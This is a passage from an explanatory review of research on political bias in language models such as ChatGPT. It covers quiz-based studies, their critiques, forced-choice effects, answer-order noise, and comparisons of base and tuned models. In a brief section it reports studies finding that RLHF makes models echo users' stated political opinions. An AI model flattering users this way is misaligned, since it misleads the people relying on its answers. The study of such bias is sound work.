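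A correlation does not measure how far left the model is. If the simulated Democrat strongly agrees with the left-wing statements and the default answer to each is a mild "agree", the two sets of answers can still correlate almost perfectly. The result also depends on whether the simulated partisans resemble real ones, and some of their answers are odd. The simulated average Republican agreed more than the simulated average Democrat that globalization should serve humanity rather than multinational companies (2.41 against 2.01). The Democrat agreed more that the rich are too highly taxed (1.50 against 1.06), the reverse of what polls find.

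Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the AI safety startup Aligned AI, raised the same problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*. He argued that if ChatGPT is bad at playing partisans, this method can make its ordinary answers look biased when they are not. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, added that the Political Compass is a popular online quiz, not a validated research tool. Motoki and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, since their main comparison matches answers statement by statement without using the quiz's scoring.

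### Narayanan and Kapoor's replication

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought that the study had more basic flaws. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report asking ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements without forcing it to choose an option:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to give an opinion | 52 (84%) | 33 (53%) |
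| Answered directly | 5 (8%) | 24 (39%) |
| Said it had no opinions, then gave one | 5 (8%) | 5 (8%) |

That February, OpenAI had said that the workers who fine-tuned ChatGPT trained it not to take sides on controversial political questions. GPT-3.5, the free version that most people used, often took sides anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor counted an answer as declining if it presented only the views of a third party, such as economists or scientists. Such an answer can still favor one side, so GPT-4 was not necessarily neutral on all of the 84% of statements where it was counted as declining.

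Their main objection was that Motoki and colleagues "didn't test ChatGPT". The study used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues also tested. It is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would have taken a side. Its finding of a political lean may still hold for text-davinci-003, which was also closer to liberals in the comparison with Pew's polls.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the prompt. When they made ChatGPT choose from a list of options, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time. The prompt in the original study required a fixed row of items for each statement, and the model never declined to answer. Few ordinary users ask for opinions this way. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI trained its models to follow such formats strictly because the output often goes into another program, which might crash if the model refused.

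Another problem was that the model produced everything in the comparison, including the partisans' answers and the "neutral" questions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that earlier researchers had used real survey answers instead. Putting dozens of questions in one prompt also lets earlier answers affect later ones.

The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, whose tests Narayanan and Kapoor describe in an update. Fraser reproduced the original result when the prompt mentioned the Democrat before the Republican, but when he swapped the two, ChatGPT mostly agreed with the Republican. ChatGPT agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time, according to a post of his quoted in *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the statements, but their published prompt always names the Democrat first, so repeating it 100 times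 would not correct for the order of the parties.

One possible explanation is that the model writes its own answer first and then tends to copy it for the next party. But Fraser tested ChatGPT, so the effect may have been weaker in text-davinci-003. Copying also cannot explain Hartmann and colleagues' results, because their prompts mentioned no parties.

The refusals do not show that ChatGPT was politically balanced, because Narayanan and Kapoor counted how often it answered, not which side it took. They accept that it may express liberal views to users, but conclude that this particular study provided little evidence of it.

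In VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers*, Victor Rangel, listed as Rodrigues on the 2023 paper, responded to criticism only in general terms. He acknowledged that some critics think the method misses nuances of ideology, relies on leading questions or reflects random variation. He and his co-authors did not consider their paper definitive.

### A second study with real survey answers, essays and images

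In a later study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, the same three researchers address some of these objections, although they do not mention Narayanan and Kapoor. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) asked GPT-4 200 times to answer a Pew quiz as an average American would, and compared its average answers with people's responses to a 2021 survey. They counted respondents as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or higher out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or lower, and as right-wing if they did the reverse.

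Motoki and colleagues fitted straight lines again, this time across 19 questions. For each 1-point rise in left-wing Americans' answers, the answers GPT-4 gave as the average American rose by 0.75 points, while the real average American's answers rose by 0.45. Neither set of answers had a clear relationship with right-wing Americans' answers. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

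This is weaker evidence than it seems. With so few questions, the slopes have standard errors of 0.16 and 0.07, so the difference between them is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. A slope also gets steeper when answers vary more from question to question, even if they don't match left-wing Americans' answers any more closely. GPT-4's answers correlated slightly less with those of left-wing Americans (0.73) than the real average American's answers did (0.80). And since GPT-4 was guessing what someone else would say, a wrong guess could reflect a mistaken idea of Americans rather than a political preference.

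The second experiment addresses the complaint that people do not use chatbots to fill out questionnaires. GPT-4 turned the quiz questions into 19 themes. For each theme, it wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from each of three perspectives: "general", left-wing and right-wing. Another language model, RoBERTa, scored how similar the essays were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on 4, with 2 ties.

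The lean to the left was largest on the size of government and offensive speech. On American military supremacy, the general essays were closer to the right. On four themes, the average scores were within 0.01 of each other, so the 13-to-4 count makes the pattern look somewhat clearer than it is.

In the third experiment, ChatGPT used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make one image for each theme and perspective. GPT-4 then rated how similar the images were, and both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro rated how similar the text descriptions used to generate them were. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general images scored 24 to 27 points closer to the left-wing images than to the right-wing ones. Gemini's ratings are useful because they do not rely on an OpenAI model to rate OpenAI output.

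ChatGPT refused to draw a right-wing view of racial equality, racial disparities or transgender acceptance, but it did not refuse any left-wing request. Its refusal messages stated that such images could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. The researchers had to ask for a "moderate right-wing perspective" on those themes, so the comparison was not quite even. These refusals are the part of the study most directly relevant to safety goals, since the stated reason was harm. But they concern three image requests and do not show that the same rules affect ChatGPT's answers about taxes or gun laws.

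The essays and images are closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice quiz, but only the quiz comparison used real people. The essay and image comparisons again relied on the model's own portrayals of the left and the right. If GPT-4's right-wing essays are more extreme than its left-wing ones, a balanced essay will resemble the left-wing ones more.

### Other quizzes and newer versions

David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, gave early ChatGPT more than a dozen political tests. The results were remarkably consistent, with labels such as "liberal" and "progressive", according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. This consistency makes it less likely that the scoring of any one test produced the lean, but it does not rule out errors that the tests share, such as forcing a choice between listed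 answers. Rozado later compared base models with tuned ones, which tests the effect of tuning more directly.

Some tests gave less clear results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study in which ChatGPT's answers were often neutral or politically balanced, especially in English. Its answers in English and Japanese differed, so its lean may depend on the language of the test.

The Political Compass has been the most common choice of questionnaire, and several groups placed ChatGPT in its left-libertarian quadrant. Its economic axis runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and its social axis from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists approximate positions, with the economic score first, of (−4, −4) for ChatGPT in the *Public Choice* study and (−3, −5) for GPT-3.5 in another study from 2023.

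A tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content can produce part of such a score. Under the quiz's scoring weights, a person who chose "disagree" for every statement would score about (−0.2, −2.4), in the libertarian left, and one who always chose "agree" would score (0.4, 2.4), in the opposite quadrant. A model that tends to reject strongly worded statements could therefore seem moderately libertarian without having any consistent views. This tendency would hardly affect the economic score, so it cannot explain a −3 or −4 on that axis.

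Motoki and colleagues (2025) note that Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions with a different technique. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports 100 runs of the Political Compass test on each of the two models, and both models' average scores fell in the libertarian left. When the researchers assigned the models a political role from each of the four quadrants, GPT-4 shifted its answers to match all four and adapted better than GPT-3.5. Comparing a model's own answers with those it gives when simulating partisans may therefore be more reliable for newer models, though a persona that lands in the correct quadrant may still not answer as real Republicans do.

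ChatGPT's political answers changed between versions. In *“Turning right”?*, Yifei Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) compared versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in more than 3,000 runs of an adapted Political Compass. Euronews (2025) reports that the models kept their "libertarian left" values but showed a significant tilt to the right over time. The shift occurred on both economic and social issues, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*.

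A model can move toward the center on this quiz without changing sides on any issue. Replacing "strongly disagree" with "disagree" on right-wing statements is enough to move its score to the right. Even after the shift, *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test of eight newer models, placed all of them except Grok on the left.

Results changed between versions, which is a reason to give a date and a model name with each one. Hartmann and colleagues tested the chatbot of December 2022, the *Public Choice* study tested text-davinci-003, and the 2025 study used essays from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. When two studies disagree, the reason may be the model, the prompt or the scoring, and often all three differ.

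All of these studies tested only tuned models, so they cannot show whether tuning caused the lean or the later shift to the right. In 2023, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT about its training, and it replied that its developers had taken every reasonable step to avoid bias. That reply is not evidence either way, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of how its developers built it.

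## How the question format changes the answer

ChatGPT often gave no opinion on the Political Compass statements when Narayanan and Kapoor let it decline, but it usually picked an answer when they required one. A test that requires an answer can therefore show a lean that users rarely see. A test can also hide a lean, because a model that answers partly at random will seem moderate even if its other answers all favor one side.

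### Forcing a model to choose

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger and colleagues, found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and none had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the wording changed slightly.

The researchers then gave the 62 statements to ten tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At first they listed the four options without telling the model to pick one. Zephyr, both GPT-4 versions and one GPT-3.5 version never picked an option, and the other GPT-3.5 version picked one only once. One of the Mistral versions picked an option for 75.8% of the statements, the highest share of any model.

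Two of the researchers read 100 of the replies that had not picked an option. Of these, 95% included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion. Only 6% were outright refusals, while 63% gave arguments for both sides and 22% for one side. A multiple-choice score leaves out all of these replies, including those that favored a side.

Next, the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions almost never complied with any instruction. The GPT-3.5 versions picked an option at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned the job or the grandmother.

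Small changes in wording also moved the scores. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and one Mistral model with ten wordings, changing only the question that introduces each statement. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9), with the economic score first, when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when they asked it to "state" its opinion. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. But both models stayed in the libertarian left under all ten wordings.

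Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were to the right, and most of those on social statements were toward libertarian positions.

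Every switch was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may simply disagree more when they write at length. A left-leaning model probably agrees mainly with left-wing economic statements, so disagreeing more often would make it look more right-wing even if its politics had not changed.

### Preferences for a letter

A model may also pick an answer because of its letter or its place in the list. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models for this, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Like OpinionQA, it measured the probability of each answer letter. Its 25 questions came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance.

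How evenly Americans' answers are split varies a great deal from question to question. They are divided almost equally between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers varied much less in this respect. A model that spread its probability widely across the answers to one question tended to do so on all of them, which suggested that the content of the questions had little effect on its answers.

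To test this, the researchers shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated

A-bias = average probability of choosing A − 1 / number of answers

When a two-answer question is asked with the answers in both orders, each answer is labeled A half the time, so a model that responds only to content will choose A half the time. Its A-bias is 0, while a model that always chooses A has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

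Averaging a model's answers over the shuffled orders cancels its preference for a letter. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever their size. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but still did not look much like the census. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A language model has no sex or income, so an even split is arguably a sensible answer to some of these questions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern with the opinion surveys used in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models generally appeared to best match the groups whose own answers were spread most evenly.

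### How noise can look like an opinion

The invented gun question from the OpinionQA example shows why. Most liberals answered "a great deal", while conservatives were spread over all four answers (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30). A model that picks at random gives each answer a probability of 0.25. The running totals of its probabilities differ from the conservatives' by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05 after the first three answers, which gives a match of 0.87.

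| Opinion match with | Liberals | Conservatives | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A, with "a great deal" as A | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Always picks A, with "not at all" as A | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Picks at random | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Picks at random 80% of the time, otherwise answers like the tuned model | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Tuned model | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

A model that always picks A looks liberal or conservative depending on how the pollster ordered the answers. The model that answers at random looks conservative only because the conservatives in the example are more divided than the liberals. If the liberals were more divided, the same answers would look liberal. The random model also matches the public better than either liberals or conservatives do.

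The fourth row matters most for claims about tuning. This model has the same preference as the tuned model but expresses it only a fifth of the time and answers at random otherwise. It matches the public almost perfectly and seems slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals. If tuning only removed the random answers, the match with liberals would rise from 0.73 to 0.90, and the match with conservatives would fall from 0.77 to 0.40. A researcher could easily mistake this for a shift from right to left.

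Something like this probably affected the OpinionQA results. The base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these are the income, ideology and religious groups whose answers are closest to an even split. People over 65, whom the models matched poorly, are the age group furthest from it. The base models' scores are therefore weak evidence that they held moderate or conservative views. The same effect, rather than the age of OpenAI's labelers, may explain the poor match with older people.

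Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberals after RLHF could also be an artifact, but their evidence for this is weaker. Random answering cannot explain the lean of text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one answer to most questions. A preference for certain answer letters could explain it, but only if those letters happened to match liberal answers on many questions. Three tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also broke the general pattern when the answers were in their usual order. The noise objection therefore weakens the claim that base models are moderate much more than the claim that tuned models lean left. But if a base model's measured position is unreliable, so is any estimate of how far tuning moved it.

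Noise has a different effect on the Political Compass. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the quiz's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Random answers average out at the center of the chart, but roughly a third of random runs would score more than 2 points to the left or right, because the standard deviation on the economic axis is about 2 points. On the social axis it is about 1.2. Always picking the first option moves the social score by 4.36 points and leaves the economic score at zero.

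The researchers gave the quiz to eight tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. They tried 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels and other features, and reversed the order of the options and labels to cancel out any preference for an answer's place in the list. Most of the models still leaned to the libertarian left on average. The smallest model got exactly the score it would have gotten by ignoring the statements, while larger models tended to be further from the center.

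Debevc and colleagues warn against calling the smallest models centrist, since they may just be failing to respond to the test's content. For the same reason, a lean that grows with model size does not show that larger models are more ideological, because they may only be better at taking the test.

### Consistency and direction

One remedy is to ask about the same policy in many ways and check whether the answer stays the same. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) built ProbVAA, a data set of 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. Each statement has three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. For "The government should tighten gun laws", the negation would be "should not tighten" and the opposite might be "should loosen".

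The researchers combined each of these six versions with 12 prompts, made up of six instructions with the two answer options in either order, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a model's position on a statement as reliable only if one answer was clearly more common across the 30 repeats. The model also had to keep its position when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer options, and reverse its answer when they reversed the statement's meaning.

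The larger models did better. Llama 2 70B gave a statistically clear answer to more than 80% of the statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B. Its agreement score across paraphrases was 0.89, close to the 0.90 of six students who answered a portion of the same test. It did worse on negated statements, where completely reversing the answers gives a strongly negative score. It scored −0.36, compared with −0.69 for the students. The two smallest models did no better than chance on reversed statements.

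On the statements that passed, the models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones, but Ceron and colleagues (2024) consider this finding reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. These larger models favored a bigger welfare state and a liberal society. They also tended to favor law-and-order policies, which are more typical of the right, and had no clear position on restricting migration. The researchers dropped the base models they tried because none gave reliable answers, so the study could not show what tuning had changed.

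A follow-up keeps the noisy answers and measures how noisy they are. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use the same statements and collect 2,160 answers to each one (6 versions × 12 prompts × 30 repeats). They summarize them as a stance score:

S = (A − D) / (A + D)

A is the number of answers that agree and D is the number that disagree. S is 1 if the model always agrees, −1 if it always disagrees, and 0 if it agrees and disagrees equally often. The sign of S gives the direction of the stance, and its distance from zero measures how consistent the stance is.

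This invented example uses the statement on tighter gun laws. Disagreeing with the reversed statement counts as agreeing with the original.

| | Agree | Disagree | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,188 | 972 | 0.1 |
| Tuned model that became more consistent | 1,944 | 216 | 0.8 |
| Tuned model that changed sides | 216 | 1,944 | −0.8 |

The base model supports tighter laws 55% of the time, and the first tuned model does so 90% of the time. Both are on the same side, but on a chart of average stances the base model would look neutral and the tuned one strongly in favor. Only the second tuned model changed sides. To tell these cases apart, a study needs to report how many statements the model changed sides on, as well as how far its average stance moved.

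A low score can have several causes. The base model might answer every prompt almost at random, or it might strongly favor one answer to each prompt but switch sides when the wording changes. Its answers might also reflect no view on guns. For example, a model that said "agree" to everything would agree with the original, its three paraphrases and the two reversed versions, which gives a score of 0.33.

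The researchers combine statements into a position on a broad issue such as welfare by giving more weight to those with scores further from zero. This keeps a few noisy answers from diluting clear ones, but it does not help when all the answers are noisy. If the score for every statement on an issue rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the combined score would too.

Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that base models had weak stances that mostly pointed in the same direction as those of the tuned models. They write that they cannot fully tell whether tuning strengthened an existing lean or mainly made the answers more consistent. The result for users is similar either way, because a chatbot that supports a policy 90% of the time is more one-sided than one that supports it 55% of the time. But the difference matters for identifying the cause, because if tuning only made the answers more consistent, the direction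 must have come from earlier training.

### Score changes after nonpolitical training

Further training can change a Political Compass score even when the training text has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained each of four small tuned models on eight data sets. The data sets covered ordinary tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, and four of them had strongly political text. The researchers gave the resulting models the quiz nearly 2,700 times in total.

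With four models, four tasks and two axes, there were 32 comparisons for each type of text. The score changed significantly in 24 of them after training on political text and in 26 after training on nonpolitical text. These counts don't include the size or direction of the changes, so political text may still have an effect of its own. But a study can't conclude from a changed score alone that the tuning data taught the model a political position. It would also need a comparison model tuned on neutral text.

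Kamal and colleagues also varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and found that these hardly affected the scores. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect, especially on the economic score.

### Avoiding the question and giving approved answers

Asking questions without answer options shows how often a model takes a side. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) asked models how far they agreed with 105 statements on American economic and social issues. The models answered in their own words, and another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did so 55.02% of the time. Versions that the researchers had trained to be openly left-wing or right-wing did so only 0.42% to 12.56%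 of the time.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies suggest. When the two off-the-shelf models they tested did take a position, they fell between the left-wing and right-wing versions. This is weak evidence, because a model can be clearly left of center and still fall between two deliberately slanted ones. The study was also a pilot, and both off-the-shelf models are now old or very small.

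A model may also give the answer people are most likely to approve of, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. To reduce it in people, they often replace direct questions about social groups with short descriptions of a person or situation. For example, respondents might read about a job applicant's education, race, gender and party registration and rate how likely they would be to hire them. Because many details vary at once, the purpose of the study is less obvious.

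This does not seem to work on tuned models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to 11 base and tuned models and to about 500 people per survey. In one survey, German respondents felt more distant from Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated people from Syria more favorably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Tuned models tended to favor marginalized groups in these surveys, although less direct tests still revealed biases against those groups.

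Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicitly mentioning gender or race triggers polite behavior that the model learned in tuning. They measured attitudes toward social groups, not support for parties or policies. But if political questions have a similar effect, a model could give liberal answers about race and gender on a questionnaire and still treat social groups less favorably in practice than those answers suggest.

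### The case for forced answers

Some researchers still use forced-choice questions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. It limits its conclusions to answers in this format. Even Röttger and colleagues found that rewording the question never moved either model out of the libertarian left, and they accept that a tuned model, unlike a base model, has default positions that a test can try to identify.

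These defaults matter when users demand a choice. Someone filling out a ballot may tell a chatbot to answer only "yes" or "no", and a company may build a program that accepts only a label. People then get the forced answer, even if the model would otherwise have discussed both sides.

But a forced answer does not show how often a model takes a side when it has other options. Suppose a chatbot declines 90% of political questions and gives liberal answers to 80% of the rest. If the same proportion holds when users force it to choose, it gives liberal answers to 80% of questions when forced and 8% when it can decline. Forced answers also do not reliably predict what a model will write at length. GPT-3.5 and Mistral reversed their position on about a third of the statements when they wrote essays.

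## The same model before and after tuning

The most direct way to test whether tuning causes the lean is to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions. Comparing the OpinionQA scores for davinci and text-davinci-003 only approximates this test, because it is unclear exactly how the two models are related. Several later studies use open models that developers released in both base and tuned versions.

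Comparing the same model before and after tuning measures the combined effect of everything the developer did after training the base model, from training on sample answers to safety training. If the base model is clearly centrist and the tuned model leans left, tuning created the lean. If the base model already leans left, tuning may have strengthened the lean or only removed noise that was hiding it.

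The noise can be extreme. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, and the tuned version still answered "no" to 1,156 of them. The base version of Llama 70B gave both answers, but its probability of "yes" hardly depended on the question, averaging 55.2% with a spread of 9 points. After tuning, the average was similar, at 50.4%, but the spread was 41 points.

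### More RLHF in the same model

In an early test, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. According to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), the test found that RLHF made models express stronger political views and echo users' opinions.

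A stronger view need not be a more liberal one. A model that echoes its users will give more conservative answers to conservatives and more liberal answers to liberals. Echoing can produce a general lean to the left only if the model assumes that anonymous users are liberal, which Törnberg and Schimmel suspect it does.

Even the model with no RLHF strongly preferred answers that matched the user's stated view, but Anthropic may already have trained it to imitate a polite, helpful assistant, in which case it was not a true base model. On one of the same sets of questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also showed this tendency, while its base models showed little or none.

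Later work also links tuning to agreement with the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and larger model size both increase this agreement on political questions when the prompt identifies the user as liberal or conservative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of agreement grew after RLHF, perhaps because the preference data favored answers that support the user's position.

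### Eleven political quizzes

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. The tests included the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and two versions of iSideWith, which matches people with parties. Each model took each test ten times. Every question came with randomly chosen instructions to pick an answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched each reply to one of the allowed options.

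The chat models scored left of center on most tests. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The Nolan Test was the exception and classified most of them as centrist. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored close to the center on most tests.

Rozado also plotted the results of a fake model that chose its answers at random, and the base models' results were mostly indistinguishable from them. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models' replies. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to identify the answer in each reply. When he checked samples by hand, GPT-3.5 was right for 93% of the chat models' replies but only 56% of the base models' replies. Many of the base models' "answers" were therefore GPT-3.5's guesses about incoherent text.

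This could hide a large lean, because random answers average out at the center of the Political Compass. If a base model had exactly the chat models' views but answered at random four times out of five, it would score about −0.7 on the economic axis and look like a centrist.

The chat and base models are also poorly matched, because the 24 chat models include Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose base models Rozado could not test. Rozado calls the base model results inconclusive and accepts that the lean could come from the original training text and appear only after tuning, even if the tuning is politically neutral.

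### Free text instead of quizzes

Free writing may be a fairer test for base models, which can continue a text even if they cannot fill out a quiz. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked models for policy recommendations for the European Union on 20 topics, such as housing and energy. GPT-4o-mini then labeled the political leaning of each text. More than 80% of the recommendations leaned left, often mentioning rent control and social housing. The base models were closer to the center, though still mildly left.

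Rozado also asked about political parties and ideologies and scored the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive):

| Average tone toward | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| Right-wing parties | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Mainstream left-wing ideologies | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Mainstream right-wing ideologies | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Far left | −0.18 | +0.06 |
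| Far right | −0.46 | −0.77 |

The chat models wrote more warmly than the base models about right-wing parties and mainstream right-wing ideologies, and less warmly only about the far right. But their tone toward the left improved much more. The gap in tone between left-wing and right-wing parties rose from 0.13 in the base models to 0.56 in the chat models, and the gap for mainstream ideologies rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

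Noise could explain part of this. If half of the base models' texts about ideologies were meaningless and scored as neutral on average, the measured gap would be half its true size, which is about what the table shows. For noise to explain the difference for parties, more than three-quarters of the texts would have to be meaningless. Noise does not explain why the base models favored the left in all three comparisons.

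A reader commenting on the article suggested that people on the left write more policy recommendations than people on the right, so asking a model for them elicits left-leaning text. That might explain the base models' mild lean, but it explains the difference between base and chat models less well, since both received the same kind of request.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) repeated the comparison for the United States with 20 chat models and six base models. One of its four methods counts two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans, so the model does not have to state an opinion. When the method was applied to a million news articles, its results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

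All the chat models' wording was closer to that of Democrats than Republicans, and the base models leaned the same way but much less. Their policy recommendations and the tone of their texts about 290 public figures showed the same pattern. The base models scored near the center only on the quizzes, even though Rozado first showed them examples of questions with neutral answers. Rozado suspects that the quiz results differed because the base models gave incoherent answers. Incoherence may also have made their lean look weaker on the other three methods, so Rozado does not rule out that tuning is politically neutral.

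Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, compared matched pairs directly. They asked the base and tuned versions of three large models to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, 100 times each:

| Votes for Biden out of 100 | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

The researchers alternated the order of the candidates. All 15 of base Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was first, so they probably reflect a preference for the first option more than support for him. Mixtral's 47–53 split is consistent with chance. But Qwen's base model was as one-sided as its tuned version, so at least one model had a clear preference before tuning.

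Potter and colleagues also asked the models about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics and measured the tone of the answers with a word list. On neutral questions, the answers about Biden were more positive than those about Trump by 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the tuned ones. The gap grew from 0.070 to 0.159 on questions about positive effects, and from 0.012 to 0.117 on questions about negative effects. All three increases are statistically significant. However, the results concern two politicians, and a model can write more favorably about Biden than about Trump without being left-wing on taxes or guns.

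### A scale from the World Values Survey

The most careful left–right comparison is *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025). It combines the Political Compass with political items from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, established surveys whose designers document how they develop and test their questions. The researchers labeled each of the 89 statements as left-wing or right-wing and as economic or cultural, and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a politically opposite version of each.

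With ten different ways of introducing the statement, that made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, mostly in free text, for a total of 88,110 answers. Another language model then classified the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The score is

lean = (R − L) / 2

where R is the share of answers that agree with right-wing statements minus the share that disagree, and L is the same figure for left-wing statements. The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has an R of 1 and an L of 1, so its lean is 0. This keeps a habit of saying yes from looking like an ideology, but a model that answers at random also scores 0.

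The base models averaged around zero. The tuned versions were further left in all three open families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral). The furthest left model was only about halfway to the end of each axis. GPT-4 was close to the center, while GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass statements alone than on the survey items, so part of its lean in earlier studies may have come from that quiz.

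The base models' political lean was unstable, so their scores of zero do not show that they were centrist. Base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it began "Please respond to the provided statement." Faulborn and colleagues discarded answers they could not classify with at least 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data and left the base models with especially wide margins of error. The tuned models never scored right of center under any of the ten introductions. Their left lean is therefore well supported, but the measured size of the shift from the base models depends on which introduction is used for the base models.

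### Favoring one country over another

If tuning can change a model's preferences, the effect should also appear on issues outside the left-right divide. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of open models on conflicts between countries. The models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from developers in the United States, France and China.

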